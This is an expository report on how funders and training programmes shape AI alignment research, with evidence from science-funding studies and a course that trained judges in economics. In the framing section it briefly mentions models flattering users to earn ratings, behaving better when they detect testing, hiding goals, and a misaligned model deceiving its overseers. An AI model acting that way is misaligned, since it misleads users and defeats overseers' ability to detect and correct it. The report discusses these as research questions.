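# How funding and training programmes steer what counts as alignment research

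## Two ideas of alignment research and how money can favour one

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend or value. According to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński's *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), the phrase first appeared around 2016 among researchers concerned with the risks of highly advanced future systems. Academics and companies then adopted it and broadened its meaning. It now covers both work on stopping a very capable system from evading human control and work on whether a chatbot reflects its users' opinions. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for much of this research and for the programmes that train new researchers, so their idea of alignment can affect which questions get studied.

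How much money goes to alignment depends heavily on what one counts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Transformer, an AI news publication whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, reports in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that the foundation funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The foundation's own figure for that year, given in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is $168 million, which includes technical safety research, security, and field-building (courses, fellowships and events that bring people into the field).

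Two more counts of the same year fall in between. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, by the foundation's chief executive (Berger, 2025), put its commitments to technical AI safety research projects at roughly $50 million. An outside count from October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, found $28 million for the year so far, 68% of it for evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do. Most of those evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. Without evaluations, the projected total for the year was about $10.8 million, close to Transformer's figure. About two thirds of the money in the outside count therefore belongs there only if measuring a model's abilities is considered part of making it safe.

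Differing definitions explain only part of the spread. The person who made the outside count classified most grants by name alone and admits to errors. The count also used the foundation's public database, which Berger warned was an increasingly inaccurate guide because it generally omits money from donors other than the foundation's main backer. Still, people who disagree about how much the foundation spent on alignment in 2024 may have different research in mind.

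### Control and justice

The technical safety framing treats alignment as mainly the problem of keeping highly capable AI systems from pursuing unintended goals or escaping human oversight. The sociotechnical value-alignment framing treats it as mainly the problem of whose values a system serves and how it affects people where they use it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the first as a problem of control and the second as a problem of justice, and finds that researchers in the two camps seldom write papers together.

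Suppose a company offers a chatbot that gives mental-health advice and was trained partly on users' ratings. A researcher with the technical safety framing would ask what that training taught it. The company wanted good advice, but a model can also earn high ratings by telling people what they like to hear. The researcher might test whether the chatbot behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested, or look inside the model for signs of a goal that its answers don't reveal. Success would mean that the chatbot reliably pursues the intended goal, and that its overseers can detect and correct it when it does not. The chatbot itself may be of secondary interest, because researchers in this tradition can't yet experiment on the superhuman systems that worry them most and use present-day models as stand-ins.

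A researcher with the sociotechnical framing would start by asking who decided what good advice is, which might have been the company, clinicians or nobody in particular. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) argues more generally that a system can carry out its operator's intentions faithfully and still fail to serve public values. The researcher might interview users, follow them for some months to see whether they grow dependent on the chatbot or stop seeing a therapist, and check whether the advice suits people from different cultures. Success would mean that users fare better, by a standard they had some say in, and that the harm doesn't fall on one group. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises alignment papers because they often leave the word "values" undefined and hardly ever address whose values they are.

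Jha and colleagues argue that the two kinds of work sometimes conflict. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, which in a mental-health chatbot could mean confirming a delusion. One remedy is to give the model better access to established facts so that it can push back. But this could also make the model more aware of its own situation, which might help a badly aligned model deceive its overseers. Other researchers may worry that a model able to override its users' beliefs gives its developer too much power. They might prefer a model that avoids challenging its user, but such a model would leave the delusion in place. The argument is conceptual. Jha and colleagues have not measured how often such conflicts arise, and they propose the question for future experiments. They also grant that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data,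 help on both counts. They describe a third idea of alignment as well, on which a system is aligned if it does the task its developer set, so a chatbot built to keep people talking could count as aligned even if it failed its users.

A paper's label is a poor guide to which framing its authors hold. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found that 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment, drawn from a large archive of language-processing research, focus mainly on technical aspects and safety constraints. Conversely, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed safety research covers a far wider range of risks than human extinction. The two framings are better understood as different views of what matters most than as separate groups of researchers.

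A definition of the field could easily cover both ideas. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers one under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. But the field does not seem to work by that definition, since people often treat research on some of those harms as marginal or outside the field. Funders help to draw the field's boundary, which affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which research their colleagues take seriously.

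### Who pays, and in what form

Foundations give away private wealth, as Coefficient Giving does with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Governments fund research through agencies and institutes. The UK has announced £15 million for its Alignment Project and £59 million for a separate programme, Safeguarded AI. AI companies contribute money or computing power. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, for example, provide computing power for the Alignment Project.

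The funding instrument, or the form the money takes, also varies. A targeted call, or request for proposals, invites applications on topics the funder has named. In an open call, applicants choose the topic and reviewers judge quality. A mentor-led fellowship supports a trainee for some months on a topic a mentor has set or agreed to. A doctoral network pays a group of universities and partners to train a cohort of PhD candidates on a shared theme. A core grant pays for an organisation's general work.

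The best current source for total AI safety funding is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that Manifund, itself a small funder, updated in November 2026. Its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 sum, or 72%. That amount depends on what one counts, because the foundation's own 2025 figure for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million.

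80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given under $5 billion in total to AI safety by the middle of 2026. The organisation, which gives careers advice and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reasons that Coefficient had given over $6 billion to all causes, that more than half of this went to causes other than AI safety, and that Coefficient provided well over half of AI safety funding through 2024. Those facts alone would allow a total nearer $6 billion, so the estimate involves some judgement. All these totals cover AI safety in a broad sense that includes policy work, and they don't separate out the money that reaches alignment research of either kind.

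### Where a programme can steer

A funder or training programme steers research when its choices change what researchers would otherwise have studied. It can do this through the wording of its call for applications, its rules on who may apply, who it picks to judge applications, how it monitors funded work, how it supervises trainees, and what it leaves unfunded.

The wording of a funding call can influence researchers before they apply. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. They argue that a call framed around technical topics implies which methods the funder values, and so discourages researchers from writing human-centred proposals. Their examples are a past OpenAI grant programme and the UK's Alignment Project. This is plausible, but it is an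 inference, because nobody has measured how many proposals went unwritten. Some calls exclude topics explicitly. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. It would probably filter out a proposal to study how the mental-health chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

Some funders explicitly restrict who may apply. For example, a US government programme on the control and interpretability of AI accepts only American universities. A less visible restriction is the lack of an open application process. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, and the Astralis Foundation, which expects to direct about $100 million in 2026, takes no unsolicited requests. Researchers unknown to these funders have little chance of getting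 a grant from them, whatever their topic.

Very few people may decide which research gets funded. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, had twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on a mix of personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. This is quick and isn't necessarily bad judgement. But someone choosing grants who thinks of alignment as control will find a proposal about control easier to assess, and there may be no second reviewer with a different background.

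Monitoring lets grantmakers keep influencing a team's work after the money has arrived. They may pay for only part of the work, promise more money if the team reaches certain milestones, or hold check-ins that range from once a year to every other week. They can also steer work unintentionally. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about, and may mistake a passing thought for a condition of funding.

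Trainees depend on their supervisors even more than grantees depend on funders. Several of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had advisers or institutions that discouraged or did not value research with human participants. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that seemed important while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. The interviewees were volunteers and, as the researchers acknowledge, probably favoured human studies to begin with, so their accounts show that this pressure exists, but not how common it is.

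What a programme leaves unfunded may matter most where some kinds of research cost much more than others. A funder with no preference among topics could still fill a field with computational work by making only small grants. One interviewee lost a major grant and could not run a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. If these two people's figures are right, a grant of $20,000, the upper limit of one fast grant scheme that Manifund lists, would pay for at least twenty computational papers or a fifteenth of the $300,000 study.

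### Why steering is hard to prove

Suppose a foundation funds a hundred researchers and most of them then publish about the oversight of advanced AI. The foundation may have picked people who already worked on oversight. This is a selection effect, a difference between funded and unfunded researchers that the funding did not cause because it existed beforehand. Or the field may have been moving towards oversight, and the foundation moved with it. Berger gives a fairly clear case of a funder responding to events. Open Philanthropy had been disappointed with the returns to its earlier technical safety grants, then expanded that work as more capable language models made the research more fruitful. The same models would have attracted researchers to the subject without any grant.

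The people involved can't easily tell whether funding made the difference either. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who suggested that a policy institute start a fellowship, and then funded it. The institute had already considered the idea, but on this account the advice and the grant persuaded it to go ahead. That may be right, or the institute might have started the fellowship a year later with someone else's money.

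A better test compares what researchers who narrowly won a grant studied before and after the competition with what those who narrowly lost studied. For example, suppose 45% of each group worked on oversight before the competition, and three years later 60% of the winners and 50% of the losers did. The winners' share would have risen by 15 percentage points and the losers' by 5, so the grant would account for about 10. The equal starting shares reduce the risk of a selection effect, and the losers' rise gives an estimate of the trend. A lottery among equally good applicants would be better still, because only chance would decide who got the grant.

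Much of the funding in AI safety is hard to study by comparing winners with narrow losers, because a foundation that finds its own grantees has no list of narrow losers. Some competitions do produce one. In a 2026 round that Manifund describes, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded and could be compared with the winners. But even a perfect comparison would miss the effect of the wording of a call for proposals, because both groups may have changed their plans in order to apply. Detecting that effect would require comparing researchers who were free to apply with similar researchers whom the rules excluded, for instance because they worked in an ineligible country.

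## Whether grants change what scientists study: evidence from other fields

Researchers who study science funding have better records for other fields than for alignment. Public agencies record who applied for a grant and who won, and publications show what each scientist worked on before and afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, biology and engineering. It bears on how much money it takes to draw a scientist to a new topic, and whether scientists do more original work when a funder supports them personally or supports a project they have proposed.

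### The price of a small change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, runs targeted calls alongside its much larger open competitions. Its staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use targeted calls largely to fund areas of science in which the agency had no active grants. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used these calls to estimate a switching cost, the money or lost output needed to get a researcher to change topics.

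Myers first needed to measure how far each call lay from each scientist's existing work. He used an algorithm, in use at the US National Library of Medicine, that scores how similar two biomedical texts are. It adds up a score for every topic the two texts share:

score for a shared topic = (weight in text A × weight in text B) ÷ frequency of the topic in the whole literature

The weights rise with how often the topic comes up in each text, and the division makes rare topics count for much more. If a scientist's papers and a call both discuss a virus that appears in one article in 10,000, the match scores a hundred times as high as an equally prominent match on a topic that appears in one article in 100.

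Myers expressed the distances in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average, and illustrated one standard deviation with projects that an outsider would probably all call virology. For a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, an average next project would be something like a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to the team's earlier work would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

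Myers then looked at who applied, using 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call that the scientist could have entered. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* The scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. In one version of the analysis, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while a budget one standard deviation larger raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. On that scale, closeness mattered about four times as much as money. Myers had to correct for competition to get this result, because a large budget attracts rivals and so lowers each applicant's chance of winning. Without the correction, scientists would seem to care less about money than they do.

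The switching cost is the effect of closeness divided by the effect of money. Myers found that scientists would give up one standard deviation of closeness only if the grant money they could expect rose fourfold. The abstract of an earlier version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as an extra $1 million a year.

Myers also found that, within the same research area and year, first-year awards from targeted calls were about 9% larger than those from open competitions, and about 22% larger when he compared awards to the same scientist. If both kinds of competition took the same effort, scientists should move to the one with larger awards until its advantage disappears. A lasting premium suggests that targeted calls take more effort, for example because scientists have to change research direction.

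The main weakness of this approach is that the premium could also compensate for other things scientists dislike about these calls. Agency staff deliberately choose neglected subjects, and scientists may have neglected them because the work is dull or unlikely to succeed. Part of the apparent cost of switching subjects would then be the cost of working on an unattractive one. Myers could also observe how far proposals departed from earlier papers only for applicants, and he used their pattern to predict the distance for everyone else. Finally, the switching cost concerns the decision to apply, which is only the first step in changing someone's research. Winners' papers at first resembled the call closely, but the resemblance weakened again within a few years.

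Targeted calls may be worth the money despite the high switching cost. Myers also estimated how much grantees published, and concluded that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

### What this would mean for a £27 million fund

A fund of £27 million, the size that the UK's Alignment Project has since reached, is worth about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound. If a fourfold increase adds $1 million a year, a grant goes from about $333,000 a year to about $1.33 million. With three-year grants, the fund could support 35 researchers at the lower amount or nine at the higher amount. The whole fund would therefore move nine people by one standard deviation, which for a virologist means going from a dengue vaccine to one for another virus in the same animal. This also assumes that applicants are certain to win. An applicant with an even chance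 would need the promise of twice as much.

Applying a biomedical estimate to AI is an assumption, and the dollar figure is the part least likely to hold. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. An AI researcher who works mainly on a computer has less equipment to replace. If only the ratio carried over, and a researcher already close to the topic cost £100,000 a year, the fund could support 90 such researchers for three years or move 22 others to the topic. If doubling the money were enough to move a researcher, it could move 45.

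Other barriers to switching topics may be just as high in AI. Myers also counts scientists' preferences and the limits of what they know how to do. A researcher who thinks the main problem is whose values a chatbot serves may not want to spend three years on detecting hidden goals, and may lack the training. Moving between the two framings of alignment could easily mean a shift of more than one standard deviation, though nobody can say how much more without a comparable measure for AI papers.

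A fund also doesn't have to pay what the average scientist would demand to change topic. Some applicants will have wanted to change anyway, and they should be cheap to recruit. But the more a fund relies on them, the less of the change is due to its grants.

Whatever the exact ratio, money goes further when a funder gives it to people who already work on its topic. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) also recommends giving resources to those already working on the subject, but for a different reason. Its results suggest that researchers' work could have less impact after they shift away from familiar areas. Such grants don't persuade many established scientists to change subject, but they can still enlarge a field, because recipients can hire people or stay in research when they would otherwise have left.

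### Whether winning makes the difference

Several newer studies follow what scientists published after a targeted call. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) is the most informative because it includes winners, rejected applicants and scientists who never applied.

The working-paper version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), reports that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued 21 targeted calls between 2011 and 2018, received 1,234 applications and funded 152. Mancuso and Broström used text analysis to score how closely each scientist's papers resembled the call, from five years before it to five years after. They matched applicants with non-applicants in Sweden who published in the same fields, had similar careers, and had done work about as close to the call in each of the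 five years before it.

Applicants moved towards the call by 0.12 standard deviations more than non-applicants. Rejected applicants moved by almost exactly as much, 0.116. The difference between winners and losers was −0.016, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (These standard deviations come from a different measure of similarity, so they can't be set against Myers's.)

One explanation is that people writing an application read about the topic, find collaborators and develop an idea, which they may pursue with other funding if they are turned down. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, a study of a Swiss grant competition, found that applicants benefited from taking part whether or not they won. If this happened in Sweden, the call steered applicants even though the grants did not, and steering the unsuccessful ones cost the foundation almost nothing.

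The applicants may instead have already been turning towards the topic, in ways their publications did not yet show, and applied for that reason. The matching can't rule this out, and Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated the two explanations. With only 152 winning applications, they could also have missed a modest extra effect of the money. Still, the result weakens a funder's case for its influence if that case rests on grantees' later papers, since rejected applicants' papers changed in the same way.

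Evidence from Britain more strongly suggests that grants themselves change what scientists study. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Recipients whose grants had aims set by the funding agency changed their research interests more than matched recipients who had proposed their own aims. But both groups tended to go back towards their original interests when the funding ended, much as the papers in Myers's data became less like the call. Madsen and Nielsen compared only grant recipients, so they can't tell whether those with agency-set aims would have changed their interests without the grant.

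In Norway and Switzerland even the temporary difference is hard to find. The Research on Research Institute analysed targeted and open grants from the two countries' main public research funders in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* (February 2026). It found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed little, about as much as those of researchers with open grants. Counting only the papers that acknowledge the funder would therefore overestimate how much the researchers had changed their focus.

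*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, a 2025 conference abstract by Brady, Traag and colleagues, describes data on more than 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others from Norwegian, Swiss and Danish funders. Initial results suggested that targeted funding aligned closely with what researchers published. This alignment doesn't by itself show that grants changed what researchers studied, because it could also arise if the grants went to people already working on those topics. To allow for this selection effect, the team planned to compare each researcher's topics before and after the grant and subtract the changes that occur under open funding.

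The newer studies fit Myers's view that established researchers are hard to move to new topics, but the small movement that does occur may come from the call for proposals or from the applicants' own plans, with the award adding little. The studies do not settle how much new people contribute, because they all follow scientists who already have a publication record. A grant may have its largest effect on the doctoral students and assistants it pays for, who have no established topic to leave.

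### Paying for people instead of projects

The studies so far are about scientists moving towards a topic that the funder chose. If a funder instead wants scientists to find topics that nobody has thought of, the structure of the grants may matter more than the wording of the call for proposals.

Applicants for a project grant have to say in advance what they will do, and reviewers usually want preliminary results. The winners then have to produce results within a few years if they hope to have the grant renewed. A line of research might have a 20% chance of producing anything publishable within three years and a 60% chance within eight. A scientist whose grant comes up for renewal in year three would be unwise to choose it, even if success would be far more valuable than anything a safer project could produce. A scientist with more time could try it, and could switch to something else without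 first asking the funder.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this idea in the life sciences in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, with scientists who held ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health. The Hughes Institute appoints investigators for renewable five-year terms, lets them choose and change their projects, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The ordinary grants have shorter review cycles, require scientists to promise results in advance and are hard to renew after a failure.

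The study compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Hughes investigators are exceptional scientists, so comparing them with average grantees would mostly measure differences in talent. The study gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled the investigators', and looked at how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

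Appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by about 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The keywords of their papers suggested that they had explored newer subjects.

The number of unsuccessful papers rose nearly as fast as total output, while the number of major successes rose much faster, as one would expect from people taking more risks. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to become better scientists, one would expect a smaller share of their papers to fail. This doesn't remove the selection effect, because the institute's judges may have seen promise, or a taste for risk, that doesn't show up in a publication record, and weighting can only correct for what the data contain.

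Even if the programme caused the whole difference, the study can't show which part of it was responsible. Every investigator got a long term, tolerance of early failure, freedom to change direction, detailed feedback from eminent reviewers, generous money and a famous name on their CV, and no group got only some of these. A funder who copied the five-year term but kept strict milestones might get none of the benefit, or all of it. It is just as hard to predict the effect of a small fellowship that offers a few months of freedom to people with no secure job afterwards, because it lacks most of the Hughes programme's other features.

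### Competition and security in Japan

Flexible funding isn't always associated with more original work. Japanese professors have traditionally received block funding, a research allowance that universities pass on without judging particular projects, and can also compete for project grants. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) compared papers funded in each way.

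The researchers took papers published between 2001 and 2006 and asked one author of each how the project had been funded. Of the 7,652 scientists they approached, 2,081 replied, including 1,399 professors in universities or hospitals. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and about three quarters of the projects met that threshold.

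To measure novelty, they looked at which journals each paper cited together. For every pair of journals, they divided the number of times the pair occurred by the number expected if papers combined journals at random. If two journals would be cited together 50 times in a year by chance but are cited together only five times, the pair scores 0.1 and counts as unusual. A paper's novelty depends on its more unusual pairs. This measure captures new combinations of existing knowledge, but it would miss a bold experiment in a paper that cites the usual journals.

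Competitively funded papers scored 0.35 points higher on novelty, a small difference on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The increase held only for some researchers. Competitive funding went with an increase of 0.60 points among senior professors but a decrease of 0.34 among assistant professors. It also went with an increase of 0.40 among men and a decrease of 0.55 among women. The estimate for women is less certain because they led only 5% of the papers, and it lost statistical significance under some other definitions of competitive funding.

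Junior researchers and women were not less original overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers accept unusual ideas more readily from researchers with an established reputation, and that those without one therefore do better with funding that doesn't need reviewers' approval.

It is again hard to tell whether grants change the work or reviewers choose different work. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking whether each project had gone as planned. If it had, they reasoned, the grant could not have changed its course, so any difference in novelty must come from which projects won. Competitive funding was associated with a similar increase in novelty whether or not plans had changed, so reviewers seem to have picked more novel projects, rather than the grants making researchers more creative. For assistant professors, competitive funding was associated with a decrease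 in novelty of 0.20 points when the project went to plan and 1.26 points when it did not, which may mean that the grants also made them more cautious.

Wang and colleagues themselves call the assumptions behind this test "perhaps heroic". One problem is that a junior researcher may write a cautious plan to win the grant and then follow it exactly. In the test, that caution would appear to result from the reviewers' choice, even though the competition had changed what the researcher set out to do. The study is also a snapshot, so it doesn't compare the same person's work under each kind of funding.

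The Japanese and American results are compatible because block funding is very different from a Hughes appointment. Each Japanese professorial unit received a standard allowance of roughly $25,000 a year regardless of past performance, whereas the Hughes institute picks a few outstanding people and supports them generously. Senior Japanese professors with a competitive grant may have had more in common with Hughes investigators than those who relied on the allowance did. In both studies, scientists who had less to fear from reviewers did more novel work, whether they were protected by the funder's rules, a reputation or a guaranteed allowance.

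### What to expect of alignment funding

If alignment resembles these fields, a targeted call should mostly attract established researchers whose earlier papers were already close to its topic, and should shift their work only slightly. If many winners came from distant subjects, that would suggest AI researchers change topics more easily than biomedical scientists. Youth alone may not make people easier to move. In the Swedish study, winners showed no extra shift in topic, and this was especially clear among junior researchers. But those researchers had already begun their own careers, so the finding may not apply to people still in training, whose topics a supervisor can influence from the start.

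Rejected applicants to an alignment funding call will probably also move towards its topic, by about as much as the winners. Both groups may drift back to their earlier topics once the money ends, unless another funder pays for the same work. Researchers could check this by tracking everything both groups publish, not only the papers that acknowledge the grant, which will almost certainly be on the funder's topic.

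Short grants tied to a project will probably keep junior researchers close to questions that reviewers already recognise, however those reviewers define alignment. Longer and more flexible support will probably produce more failures and more unexpected work, including some that falls outside the funder's idea of alignment.

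## What training does to later work: doctoral funding and a course for judges

Scientists who changed topic for a grant tended to return to their old interests when the money ended. Doctoral students have few earlier interests to return to, so the people who fund and supervise a doctorate might influence a researcher's choice of topics for decades. That influence is hard to measure because students and advisers choose each other. If a student writes a thesis on ageing in worms under an expert and keeps studying the subject for the rest of their career, the adviser may have shaped that interest, or the student may have chosen the adviser because of it.

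### Fellowships, traineeships and assistantships

American graduate students in the sciences receive funding in several ways. A fellowship goes to the student, who usually has some freedom to choose what to work on. A research assistantship is a job on an adviser's grant, so the student normally works on the adviser's topic. A traineeship is a funded place on a university's training programme. In 2024, 136,582 full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health relied mainly on research assistantships, compared with 50,559 on fellowships and 12,113 on traineeships, according to *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, a table from NCSES, the US government's science statistics office. An agency that funds research projects is therefore also paying for a lot of training, which the adviser directs.

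A task force at the National Institutes of Health recommended moving students from assistantships to fellowships and traineeships. In *Training the scientific workforce*, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) examined the possible effects of this move, using survey data from biomedical departments and their new PhDs. To avoid a selection effect, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect how students are funded but have no other connection with their careers.

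More traineeships and fellowships led departments to enrol more students, particularly women. But *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* reports that students supported mainly as research assistants were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely than fellows to take a research and development job. It suggests this is because an assistant's work adds to the adviser's own output, which gives the adviser an incentive to train and manage the assistant closely. If so, fellowships may give students the most freedom but less help.

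Postdoctoral fellowships seem to keep people in research. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, used records of everyone who applied for a National Institutes of Health postdoctoral fellowship between 1996 and 2008. They estimate that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. Limiting the study to applicants removes one selection effect, since all of them wanted the fellowship.

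These studies measure whether people stay in research and win grants, but provide little evidence about which questions they go on to study. Basic information about graduate funding is also incomplete. Congress required the National Science Foundation to study this funding by August 2023, but the foundation had not begun by March 2026, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

### How far students follow their advisers

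Other researchers have used publication records to look at topics directly. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), a study of bioscientists, measures how much of a person's training-period work continues after graduation:

topic continuity = (training-period topics that reappear after graduation) ÷ (all training-period topics)

Someone who published on ten topics as a student and returned to six of them would score 0.6, whether they added no new topics or thirty. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a career stayed narrow. We also can't tell from the score where the six topics came from.

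Former students often outdo their mentors on topics moderately similar to the mentors' own. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) found this by comparing the citations that students and their mentors received on different topics. In chemistry, about 37% of former students had more impact than their mentor on secondary topics but less on primary ones.

*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorted computer scientists by how independent of their doctoral advisers they later became. The most independent group had written 49% of their doctoral papers with their adviser, compared with 61% in the middle group and 69% in the least independent. The advisers of the two most independent groups were about equally successful. The pattern may arise because some advisers give students more room, or because some students were already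 more independent-minded when they arrived.

Advisers also connect students with their own collaborators, which may help keep former students on familiar topics. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that graduates of late-career advisers were more likely than graduates of early-career advisers to work with the adviser's collaborators in the five years after the PhD. The pattern was reversed in medicine and health, perhaps because students of early-career advisers in those fields have more co-authors per paper, and so more chances to keep working with at least one of them.

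None of this separates the adviser's influence from the original match. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, observe that people often match on only the few things that matter most for the relationship. A student who wants to study cancer looks for an adviser who studies cancer, and may never ask whether the adviser has founded a company. If the adviser has, and the student later founds one too, the adviser's example is a plausible cause. By the same reasoning, an adviser's influence on research topics is especially hard to identify, because students often choose advisers for their topics.

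Random assignment removes the problem. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned students to mentors, some of whom were entrepreneurs. Students whose mentor was an entrepreneur were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, especially if their parents were not entrepreneurs. So a mentor can change someone's career, at least among students interested enough to take the class. The larger effect on students with less earlier exposure matters for any programme that prefers applicants who are already committed to its subject.

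### An economics course for federal judges

One of the most thorough studies of how training affects experts' later work comes from law. In 1976 Henry Manne, an American legal scholar, began teaching economics to federal judges at beachside hotels. Manne belonged to the law-and-economics movement, which holds that judges should consider costs, benefits and incentives. On its account of negligence, for example, a business should take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A business need not build a $10,000 fence to prevent a 1% chance of a $500,000 injury, because the expected loss is only $5,000.

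Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of the course. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) quotes Manne's account of asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that relied heavily on antitrust law. All eleven paid. In January 1980 the *Washington Post* reported that the centre running the course had 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer, and that they almost always had cases before a federal judge somewhere. Manne then agreed to use only foundation money for the direct costs of the judges' courses. Corporate money still covered the centre's overheads and its other programmes, so this may have been mostly a change in accounting.

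Much of what is known about how the course worked comes from *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999). Butler once directed the centre and calls Manne a benefactor and close friend, though he resigned from the job in anger. Manne invited all federal judges, covered their expenses and admitted them in the order they applied. The first class had 19 judges and lasted two and a half weeks, after which Manne cut the course to two weeks. From 1977 until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places. By 1990 about 40% of sitting federal judges had attended.

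Manne insisted that the course taught economics as a science and left judges to work out the legal implications. The teachers included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, and Paul Samuelson, who told the judges he was there for "ideological balance". But Samuelson lectured mainly on finance and international trade, while economists who favoured free markets taught most of the core material on prices and competition. At meals, Manne had the instructors sit at different tables so they could steer the conversation towards economics.

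### What changed after the course

Judges who chose to attend were different from those who never did, and their rulings were already changing in different ways. Ash, Chen and Naidu therefore left the others out of their main analysis and relied on the date of attendance. Suppose two judges on the same court both want to attend, but one gets a place in 1979 and the other has to wait until 1981. The change in the first judge's rulings between 1978 and 1980 can be compared with the change in the second judge's over the same period. Courts assign most cases at random, so the two should have heard similar ones. In simplified form, the model is:

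outcome = judge's usual level + level for that court and year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error

γ is the estimated effect of the course. The party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict when the judge attended, which supports the method, although older judges tended to attend earlier. The comparison group also included judges who had already attended, so the method assumes that the course's effect on them had stopped changing.

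Ash and colleagues measured economic language with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They scored each opinion by its closeness to terms such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". They also recorded how judges on the appeal courts voted. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error can't be reliably distinguished from zero.

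| Outcome in the appeal courts | Within six years of the course | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language (standard deviations) | +0.36 (0.13) | +0.03 (0.10) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (percentage points) | +15.7 (6.7) | +17.2 (4.8) |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases (percentage points) | +30.4 (13.0) | +5.1 (7.0) |
| Conservative votes in other cases (percentage points) | +5.9 (7.4) | +2.8 (4.8) |

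The votes against agencies are the best evidence of a lasting change. In the main analysis, however, some judges seem to have been turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended the course, so they may have signed up because their views were already shifting. This earlier trend disappears in several other versions of the analysis while the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues say they can't rule out that explanation.

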